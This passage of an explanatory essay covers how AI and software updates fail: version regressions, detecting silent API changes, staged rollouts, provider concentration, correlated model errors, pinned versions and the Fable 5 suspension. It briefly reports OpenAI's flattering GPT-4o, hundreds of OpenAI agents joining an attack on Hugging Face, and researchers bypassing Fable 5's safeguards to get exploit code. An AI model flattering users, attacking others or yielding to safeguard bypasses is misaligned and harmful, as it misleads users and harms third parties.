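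The Qwen changes were too large to be noise, since the typical changed question moved by nine answers out of ten. The Llama figures are less certain, because Cacioli's counts of changed questions add up to 426 in one place and 591 in another. With Llama, asking each question only once missed 42 per cent of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were noise. Cacioli estimates that three repetitions are enough for a reliable comparison. These models have 7 to 8 billion weights, so the rates may differ for the much larger models behind the main chatbots.

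If a provider could predict which answers would get worse, it could send those questions to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a warning sign across six updates of small open models and six sets of questions in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. They found none that worked best everywhere. For multiple-choice questions, the best sign was the new model's low confidence in its answer. For harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to the same answer helped more often.

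Most of these tests used only questions that the old model had answered correctly, but in practice a provider wouldn't know which questions those were. Without that knowledge, the new model's confidence was a much poorer guide on one of the multiple-choice sets. Using it to pick the flipped question from a pair with one flipped and one other question worked about 60 per cent of the time, down from more than 80 per cent. Guessing would work 50 per cent of the time.

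Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old model. This clearly helped in only one of the three cases they highlight, where it produced three more correct solutions to 164 programming problems, a gain of 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, they lost about as many correct answers from the new model as they recovered from the old one.

Developers can try to prevent flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reviews several methods, including distillation, which here trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs to preserve its good answers, and ensembles, which combine several models. Some researchers set a maximum rate of flips as a condition of training. Others keep the old model's predictions and choose between old and new for each question. The paper's own method lets a model decline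 to answer, with a threshold chosen to limit how many correct answers it loses. Each approach has a drawback, such as extra computing, unanswered questions or a new model that keeps some of the old one's errors.

Llama and Qwen got worse on almost entirely different questions, so a customer can't learn from one update what to check in the next. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies building on hosted models test each update on their own tasks before adopting it.

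### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can sometimes detect an update that the provider never announced. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten providers and asked for one token in reply. They recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, but a lasting shift in their average suggests that something has changed. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. It costs about 14 cents per service a year.

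In just over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, all but three in models with published weights and none at OpenAI. No provider confirmed a change. Two said they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply. The method works only on services that reveal their probabilities, and only 23 per cent of those the researchers checked did so. It also can't distinguish an improvement from a fault or a change of hardware. It is therefore best used to decide when auditors should run a fuller test.

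A fuller test can give very different results when repeated a short time later. Kirgis and colleagues compared their GPT-5 results from early October 2025 with those of an earlier project that had used the same prompts and API model name in August. The model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour in August, and roughly the reverse in October. OpenAI can point that model name to newer versions, so some change was to be expected. The reversal appears to be an improvement, but it also means that by October the August audit no longer described the model people were using.

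A single summary score can hide such changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a hosted model changed between June and August 2026 under the most fixed name its provider offered. One component of its bias in answering moral questions halved, while a related component stayed exactly the same. But a small difference may not reflect a real change, because the same model can answer the same question differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeating a question to the same version produced a different answer 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time. It criticises studies of model drift for not stating the smallest change they could detect.

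### What a gradual release tests

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the level of cybersecurity ability that the company classes as critical. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that businesses got it first so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems, and compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of its model Mythos. The release therefore had a different purpose from a canary, although it was staged in a similar way.

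Limiting access makes sense when the danger is misuse. If one user in a million would use a model to attack a hospital, a control group does little to reveal the harm, because the victims aren't in either group and the attacker may rate the answers highly. Giving fewer people access, and knowing who they are, lowers the risk even if the provider measures nothing.

Early access for selected customers is a poor test of how the model treats everyone else. Cybersecurity companies are unlikely to find out whether it flatters lonely teenagers, and a few days are too short to detect harm that builds over weeks. Their reports also lack a baseline for comparison. OpenAI published praise from customers within days of the launch, but a seller chooses which customers to quote, and new customers may be trying the model on new tasks. OpenAI's staff had used Astra for weeks before that. Their use can reveal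 obvious faults, but they aren't typical users either.

A provider can limit access and run a trial at the same time. If 200 organisations qualify for early access, the provider can randomly choose 100 to get the model first, then compare the two groups for a month before admitting the rest. Paying users could also receive the model in random order, with those still waiting as the control group.

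## Dependence on a few providers

Some faulty updates will get past any test or staged release. The harm they do depends partly on whether the affected customers have an alternative. According to the fifth premise of the argument from precedent, many don't, because hospitals, banks and software firms build on the same few models.

### Shared suppliers, shared components, shared mistakes

Failures are correlated when they occur together because they share a cause. "Dependence on big technology companies" can refer to at least three ways that failures become correlated.

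Many customers may use the same supplier. When Exchange Online failed in November 2026, every organisation that kept its email there was at risk, and each knew that it depended on Microsoft.

Competing suppliers may also rely on the same component without their customers knowing. ChatGPT and Claude both had trouble when Cloudflare failed in November 2025, so a company that paid for both had less protection than it may have thought.

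Finally, products from different suppliers can make the same mistakes even if all their servers are working, so status pages won't show the problem. If two AI models misread a contract clause in the same way, a lawyer who uses one to check the other will be wrongly reassured.

### One provider or ten

Suppose a provider has a 1 per cent chance each year of an outage that lasts a day. If everyone uses that provider, everyone loses the same day, on average once every 100 years.

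Now suppose ten equally reliable providers each serve a tenth of the customers and fail independently. Each customer still has a 1 per cent chance of losing a day, so the average loss is the same. At least one provider fails in 9.6 per cent of years (1 − 0.99¹⁰), but each failure affects only a tenth of the customers. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, and the chance that they all fail on the same day is even smaller.

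Splitting the market therefore helps only if one outage for everyone is worse than ten smaller ones at different times. It usually is, because when only one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can go to the next hospital and technicians can come from elsewhere. The last column of the table assumes that harm grows with the square of the share of customers affected, so an outage that hits half of them does a quarter as much harm as one that hits all. The harm with a single provider is set at 100. The shared component in the last two rows fails for a day in 0.5 per cent of years, and every provider fails when it does.

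| Arrangement | A given customer loses a day | Someone loses a day | Everyone loses the same day | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One provider | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| Ten equal providers | 1% | 9.6% | Practically never | 10 |
| Ten providers, one with 70% of customers | 1% | 9.6% | Practically never | 50 |
| Ten equal providers, shared component | 1.5% | 10.0% | 0.5% | 60 |
| A hundred equal providers, shared component | 1.5% | 63.6% | 0.5% | 51 |

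The shared component cancels more than half of the benefit of having ten providers, even though it is twice as reliable as any of them. Adding another 90 providers hardly helps. If one of the ten providers is dominant and the other nine are small, the expected harm is the same as with two equal providers.

The component matters even more to a customer who keeps a backup provider. Two independent providers would fail on the same day about once in 3.65 million years. If both rely on the component, the customer loses both about once in 200 years, almost always because the component failed.

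Using more suppliers can also make a customer less safe. A company that relies on ten suppliers, each for a different step of its business, needs all of them to be working and will have an outage in 9.6 per cent of years.

### Services that failed together

An outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in October 2025 shows how many services can depend on one component. It began with the database service DynamoDB in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region. InfoQ (2025) reports that the trigger was a latent defect in the automated system that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the directory computers use to find each other's addresses. Programs could no longer find the database. There was no rollout to stop, because the outage wasn't triggered by a pushed release.

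Other AWS services that rely on DynamoDB then failed too, including the one that starts new virtual machines. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the database itself had errors for just under three hours, but the whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours. Most of its users probably hadn't realized they depended on Amazon.

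A month later, an oversized file stopped much of Cloudflare's network. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT and OpenAI's video service Sora among the affected applications, and mentions reported problems at Claude and the online shopping company Shopify. According to the article, about 20 per cent of the world's websites use Cloudflare. *Cloudflare outage impacts thousands, disrupts transit systems, ChatGPT, X and more* (Chapman, 2025) also lists the online game League of Legends. The AI models were probably still running, but many people couldn't reach them.

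The failure of a dependency can also make a service worse without stopping it. During the same outage, Cloudflare's email security product lost a source of data on the reputation of internet addresses. It kept processing email but detected spam less accurately.

In November 2026, a latent defect in Microsoft's gateway servers affected OpenAI and Anthropic through their connectors, which let a model search a user's Microsoft 365 mail and calendar. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* reports that OpenAI recorded elevated errors in its connector and that Anthropic's mail, calendar and search tools failed for many requests. Switching from ChatGPT to Claude wouldn't have helped someone who wanted a model to find an email, since both would have had to search the same mailbox. The investor Philip Ma said in Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's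 global outage?* (2026) that a second application offers little protection if it depends on the same failed systems.

Shared components can fail for physical reasons too. In October 2026 a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to a Google data centre in London. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists Revolut, HSBC, Lloyds Bank and Royal Mail among the businesses affected. Competing financial companies had trouble on the same day because they used the same cloud.

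Outages can also cluster by coincidence. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) lists the Google and Microsoft failures alongside a nationwide halt to American flights on 13 November and a fault at the bank JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. It concludes that the failures were probably separate, but blames dependence on a few providers for much of the damage.

Faults in ordinary infrastructure caused the outages at AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 is a closer parallel to the fifth premise, because it also affected some customers who used Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Buying Claude from a second cloud would not have given those customers an independent backup, since they would still have depended on the same model provider.

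### The monoculture argument

A farmer who plants a single variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the same kind of reasoning to computers and argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. If most computers run the same system, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against most of them. A faulty update from the supplier can also harm most of them at once, without any attacker.

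*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a monoculture can do harm even without a shock. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that makes fewer errors than the firm would but gives both firms the same ranking. A firm chosen at random hires first, and the other then hires the best remaining candidate on its own ranking.

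They prove that, however accurate human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would hire better people if neither used it. The proof depends on two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking.

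A small example shows the effect. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Staff put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard way to describe rankings with errors, the average value of the person a firm hires is:

| | Rival relies on its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
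| Firm relies on its staff | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gets a better hire with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms use it, and the average quality of each firm's hire is 1.236. The average would have been 1.241 if both had relied on their staff, because the second firm's independent ranking gives it a chance to spot a good candidate whom the first firm missed.

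The loss here is less than half a per cent, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first 61 per cent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large such losses can get in a related model of hiring, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

Other research focuses more on who gets rejected. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how often every system fails the same individual, then divides this by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. If two systems each wrongly reject 10 per cent of people, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly reject about 1 per cent. If both wrongly reject 4 per cent instead, the ratio is 4.

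In the experiments with credit and census data, models trained on the same records usually had a higher ratio than models trained on different records from the same source. The error rates were nearly identical, so an accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the difference.

Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects on how alike outcomes were. In a test with photographs of celebrities, models built on a shared foundation model failed on the same people less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that the foundation model's much broader training kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the small photo collection.

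In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. With a shared algorithm, the first firm's runner-up may become the next firm's first choice. They think a stronger objection is that a single algorithm wastes the information that several different ones could provide.

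The reply on exclusion assumes that the number of places is fixed. But a bank may lend to everyone above a certain score, so if all banks use the same model, a person it misjudges could be refused every loan without anyone else gaining one. Likewise, when a provider has an outage, its customers' losses don't become gains for an equal number of other people.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

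*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public sets of multiple-choice tests to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on one set, the wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on the other, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

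More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller set, having the same developer was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with more than 5 points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate of agreement for legal questions, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

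Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so matching mistakes don't prove that models learned them from a common source. The cause makes little difference to someone using one model to check another, because the checking model can miss mistakes it would also make.

These figures don't show how often two models fail on the same question in the first place. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this by asking models which of two answers was better. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92 per cent of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two models that are each wrong 8 per cent of the time would both be wrong on 0.64 per cent of questions if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8 per cent with a correlation of 0.56.

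Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation of their errors. The three models are worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding three versions of Google's Gemini brings the total to only 1.9. Adding five small open models raises it to 3.8, because their errors have little in common with those of the strong models. But a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the original three, so the extra independence didn't make up for the small models' lower accuracy.

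The correlation is also high on tasks that aren't multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. By the same formula, 30 estimates with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. However, the human figures come from different questions, and an event nobody expected will make all good forecasters wrong in the same direction.

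Pairwise correlations between models' errors can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on only 2.1 per cent. No method of choosing among the models' answers can help with such problems, since none of the answers is right.

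With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. Chen wrote this preprint alone and works at a company, KAIKAKU. A wrong answer key would also make all the models appear to fail, so some of the 17 may not be real failures.

All these results depend on what counts as independence, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and every model gets them right, while each model gets 40 per cent of the hard half wrong. Each model is then wrong on 20 per cent of the whole test, so if errors were independent across the test, two models would both be wrong on 4 per cent of it. But two models that share nothing will both be wrong on 16 per cent of the hard half, or 8 per cent of the test. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25 only because some questions are harder than others.

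Hossain and colleagues tried to remove this effect by estimating each question's difficulty from the small models' results. The correlation among the strong models hardly changed. This suggests that these models share more than a tendency to fail on hard questions, although questions that are hard for a small model may not be hard for a large one.

The choice of models and tasks matters too. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Most models' deviations correlated at about 0.90, but those of Claude and Gemini, the two best in the study, correlated at only 0.12. This is the reverse of the pattern Kim and colleagues found, so better models don't always fail in the same places.

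Mistakes that AI models share are a weakness in any plan to have one model supervise another, but they are less relevant to faulty updates. When Anthropic's misconfigured servers put Thai characters into English answers, models from other companies had no reason to do the same, and a customer could have used one of them. Providers are more likely to fail together if they make similar changes at about the same time. For example, several could train on users' ratings and produce flattering models, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

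Copies of a single model may be even more alike. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Can customers switch?

Sending a question to a different model is easy. Chen reached all 67 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to models from many companies, and testing them all cost about $111. But a company that relies on OpenRouter for its backup may lose access to every model if OpenRouter fails.

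Getting a second model to do the same job is harder. A company may have spent months adjusting its instructions to one model and checking the results. Cacioli found that successive versions of Llama and of Qwen can give different answers to many questions, and a model from a different company could easily differ more. These differences may be acceptable in a tool that summarises news articles, but a tool that extracts doses from medical records needs to be tested with the second model before anyone relies on it.

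Software can switch to a backup model automatically when requests fail, but not when answers get worse, so a backup would probably have gone unused for weeks during Anthropic's routing fault. A customer can reduce this risk by regularly sending the same test questions to the main and backup models, which would also show whether the backup still works.

Choosing the best model for each question is harder still. On a mix of standard tests, Chen's best single model was right 92.3 per cent of the time, while choosing perfectly among 15 models would have raised that to 96.7 per cent. The automatic choosers did almost no better than the best single model. One of them, a model that read a description of each candidate's strengths, picked the same candidate for every question. Deciding to move all requests away from a provider that is plainly down is much simpler.

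Even a well-prepared backup may not have room for everyone. Suppose a provider that handles 60 per cent of all requests fails, and half of its traffic moves to the others. Their load would rise from 40 to 70 per cent of the usual total, an increase of 75 per cent. Few companies keep that many expensive chips idle, so the remaining providers would have to turn some requests away or risk failing too. Customers who have reserved capacity with another provider are safer than those who open an account on the day of the failure.

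The number of AI providers is a poor measure of how much people depend on a few of them. Chen found 21 providers whose models were available through one service, but most requests could still go to one or two of them. ChatGPT has so many users that a failure at OpenAI would probably send a very large number of people looking for an alternative. People who use OpenAI's models inside other companies' products often can't choose another model.

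Haranas reports that after drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, AWS customers had to shift their work to other Amazon data centres. This protected them against the loss of a building, but would not have helped with a fault in software that all of Amazon's data centres run.

### The case for a large provider

A large provider may be the safest choice for each of its customers. It can afford engineers on duty at all hours, spare data centres and monitoring systems that a small company could not build. If it fails half as often as a small provider and repairs each failure in half the time, its customers lose a quarter as many hours. But on the earlier scale, the expected harm to society is 25 if everyone uses the large provider and 10 if ten small ones share the market. Each customer gains by choosing the large provider, but the combined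 risk rises, much as with the two hiring firms.

A single supplier can also protect all its users at once. When researchers disclosed the React vulnerability in December 2025, Cloudflare could add protection for all its customers without waiting for each website owner to act. Similarly, OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o for everyone. If a thousand companies had been running their own copies, some would probably still be using it.

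Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination is also simpler to detect and correct when one algorithm determines the outcome than when many interact. Kim and colleagues found another benefit of a shared model in a simulated job market. When firms chose at random, applicants who sent out 30 applications were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who sent one. When all firms used the same model, they were only about twice as likely, so people with less time to apply were at less of a disadvantage. The applicants who were hired also got jobs they preferred, since those the model favoured had offers from many firms and could choose. But the firms did worse because they missed more of the best candidates.

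A second supplier also costs money even in years without an outage. The customer has to test both models, follow both providers' updates and fix whatever those updates break. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what an outage would cost. The monitoring company New Relic, which has an interest in high estimates, puts the average cost of a serious business outage at $1.85 million an hour, according to Haranas. At that rate, a 1 per cent yearly chance of a day-long outage costs $444,000 a year on average, which would pay for a lot of testing. For a company that would lose $100,000 in a day, the same risk costs $1,000 a year, and a backup that takes an engineer a week to set up is probably a waste of money.

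Companies choosing a provider don't consider the harm to others when many customers fail together. A hospital that chooses the most popular provider isn't charged for the extra strain on nearby hospitals when they all lose the same system. Regulators have begun to deal with this in finance, where the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets rules for how financial companies prepare for technology failures.

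## Who decides when an update arrives

A customer that can't do without a supplier can still avoid many of that supplier's faulty updates by letting other customers install them first. To do this, it needs control over when a change takes effect. With a pushed update, the supplier keeps that control unless it shares some with its customers or a government steps in. Who should have it depends partly on who gets hurt when a change arrives too early or too late.

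### Staying a version behind

In July 2024 CrowdStrike's customers had some control over the sensor's code but none over its detection rules. Mount Holyoke College, a customer, describes the options for the code in *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates* (2025). CrowdStrike releases a new version about ten times a year. By default a computer runs the version before the latest, so its code is usually not much more than 30 days old. Customers who want fewer changes can use long-term versions, which CrowdStrike releases every June and December and supports for 12 months. CrowdStrike recommends that customers stay within two versions of the latest to keep its breach warranty, which covers some of the costs of a successful attack.

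Customers who stay on an older version of a program can still receive changes to it. On 9 October 2025, according to the distributor Macnica (2025), CrowdStrike released corrected builds of six versions of its Windows software at once and announced that it would remove older builds from the list customers could choose from. Customers on the latest version and customers two versions behind got the corrections on the same day, so staying behind gave no protection against a mistake in the corrections.

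Software held at one version may also stop working when something it depends on changes. CrowdStrike planned to replace the certificates that secure the sensor's connections in March 2026. A notice from Macnica (2025) told customers who had kept their Linux sensors on one specific build to upgrade before then.

After the crash, CrowdStrike promised customers a say in when and where they receive content, and release notes describing each update. CrowdStrike's *default_content_update_policy*, a page for administrators, sets out the options for four categories of content. Customers can take new content early, take it at general release or pause it. Those who choose general release can add a delay of one to 72 hours. They can also pin a category, which means keeping one version of it until they decide to change. Customers can delay or pin content that CrowdStrike classes as "system critical",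 but they can't pause it.

These options would have helped in July 2024, when CrowdStrike's faulty file was live for 78 minutes. A customer with a one-hour delay would still have received the file, 18 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it. A two-hour delay would have prevented delivery altogether, assuming that a withdrawal also cancels pending deliveries.

A company can also set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later*. A hospital could install new content on a few test computers immediately, on office computers after four hours and on operating theatre computers after 24. This would give it a small staged rollout of its own, regardless of how the supplier releases updates.

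Delaying an update protects a customer only if other customers install it first. Suppose ten million machines run a product, an update crashes one in 10,000 of them, and the supplier notices after about 50 crashes. If 5 per cent of the machines take the update immediately, those 500,000 machines produce the 50 crashes and the supplier can stop the rollout. If only 1 per cent take it immediately, there are about ten crashes, which the supplier may overlook. In that case the faulty update reaches the other 9.9 million machines when their delay ends. A supplier that lets customers wait therefore needs to recruit a group to go first, as CrowdStrike does with its early-access customers.

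### Pinned AI models

Companies that call AI models through an API often have a similar choice. OpenAI, for example, has offered GPT-4o under a general name, which it could point to newer versions, and under dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, each of which refers to one fixed version. A law firm that uses a dated name can test the next version on its own questions and switch when it is satisfied with the answers.

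How much a customer can hold still depends on how it gets the model:

| Way of using the model | Who decides when the weights change | Who decides when the system prompt changes | Who decides when the serving software changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat product | Provider, sometimes with a menu of models | Provider | Provider |
| API, general name | Provider | Customer | Provider |
| API, dated name | Customer, until the model's retirement | Customer | Provider |
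| Downloaded weights | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The provider controls the serving software in every row but the last. Anthropic's three faults of August 2025 were all in that software or its settings, so requesting an exact model version did not protect users from them. System prompts cause similar problems in finished products. In April 2026, Claude Code users who stayed with one model still got the new instruction to be brief. Even a fixed model name does not fully guarantee unchanged behaviour, since the hosted model whose moral judgements shifted in the summer of 2026 had a fixed name.

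Providers eventually retire pinned models too, because each old model takes up chips that they could use for a newer one. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic promises API customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which may be too short for a company that has to test the replacement on medical records. Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this doesn't give customers the right to keep using them.

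### GPT-4o disappears from the menu

People who use a chat product can't pin a model version. At best they can pick from a menu that the provider can change. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day, although developers could still reach GPT-4o through the API. Many users complained that the new model was colder or that it disrupted routines they had built around the old one. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, but not for people on the free plan.

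Altman promised plenty of notice before any later removal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu again on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that was probably several hundred thousand people.

The protests show that a sudden withdrawal can hurt users even if the replacement is better on average, but not that keeping GPT-4o was good for the people who wanted it. Users in OpenAI's April 2025 trial had also preferred the sycophantic version, and a flattering model may harm the very people who are most attached to it.

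### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government order took Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its launch. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order, an export control directive, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

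The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Americans lost access to a model that the order still allowed them to use. Customers could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic repeated the tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. But this account comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in calling the finding minor. Anthropic also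 says that the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Anthropic's post gave no date for its return on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Reports of the suspension's length range from two weeks, in Bove's (2026) *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, to three, in *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* gives 19 days, which fits Anthropic's dates.

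Fable 5 behaved slightly differently when it returned, because Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests for signs of misuse. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead.

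The benchmark group BridgeMind reported that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, and its score for restructuring code from 73.6 to 38.4. BridgeMind blamed the classifier for sending too many tasks to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK notes that nobody had independently verified these results. Even if the true drop was much smaller, a customer who had tested Fable 5 in June would have needed to retest it in July, though its name had not changed.

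Anthropic objected that a narrow way round the safeguards shouldn't lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models if a law sets out a fair and transparent procedure. Such a procedure might have allowed a step short of full suspension, such as a deadline for fixing the safeguards while the model stayed online. Anthropic has since promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, so that officials can test them and their safeguards before broad release.

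### When holding back harms other people

A company that delays a software update goes without the fixes in it until it installs the update, and during a fast attack even a short delay can do more harm than a faulty release. The company bears much of that risk, but some falls on others, because attackers can steal customers' records and use hijacked computers to reach new victims.

When customers can delay updates to an AI model's safeguards, nearly all the risk may fall on other people. If Anthropic had allowed customers to stay with Fable 5's earlier classifier, anyone who wanted to misuse the model would have chosen it. The new classifier could then have inconvenienced honest programmers without stopping the people it was meant to stop.

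This is a reason to divide control. Customers could decide, within limits, when to adopt new weights, while the provider kept the right to change safeguards for everyone. CrowdStrike's refusal to let customers pause system-critical content follows a similar logic. But a fault in a safeguard that customers can't refuse can affect all of them, and Fable 5's classifier shows that a safeguard can make a product worse at ordinary work. It is therefore most important for a provider to test the changes that customers can't delay and, when there is time, to release them in stages.

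### What suppliers have agreed to

Three months after the CrowdStrike crash, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and Australia's cybersecurity centre published *Safe Software Deployment*, a voluntary guide for software companies. It recommends that companies plan, develop and test a release, use it internally, give it to a canary group, and then roll it out to everyone else in a controlled way. They then use the lessons to plan the next release. This advice could apply to a model update, but the guide doesn't address the difficulty of recognising a bad answer from a model.

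Microsoft has more leverage over security companies because their products need close technical access to Windows. It grants some of that access through a membership programme, the Microsoft Virus Initiative. Since 2025, members have had to test how they respond to incidents and release updates gradually, to one group of machines at a time, while watching for harm.

The condition is still a private company's rule. Microsoft writes it and judges whether members have met it, while also selling a competing security product, Defender. Nobody has quite the same power over AI providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could ask for staged updates as a condition of offering Anthropic's models on their clouds, but they also develop AI models.

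### What the law requires

None of the laws considered here requires a provider to release updates to an AI model in stages. Some require a company to test or assess a change beforehand, and others let supervisors ask about it.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and mainly binds banks, insurers and other financial companies. They must record, test and approve changes to their computer systems, and plan how to recover if a change fails. A bank that uses a hosted model can't do this for changes it doesn't control, so it has to get what it needs through its contract with the provider. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* lists the terms such contracts must cover, including notice of incidents, recovery plans, audits and the right to leave. On 31 July 2026 the EU's financial supervisors published what they expect of companies that face risks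 from the most advanced AI models. Their statement puts no new legal duties on AI providers, but customers will raise these expectations with them.

DORA also lets the supervisors oversee technology companies that are critical to finance. They named 19 on 18 November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA*. The supervisors can inspect these companies, make recommendations and demand plans to fix problems. If serious problems persist, national authorities can make financial companies suspend or end their use of a service. PwC Legal's *The Joint Committee Of The European Supervisory Authorities* describes plans for a first full round of oversight in 2026, with a lead overseer and joint examination teams for each company.

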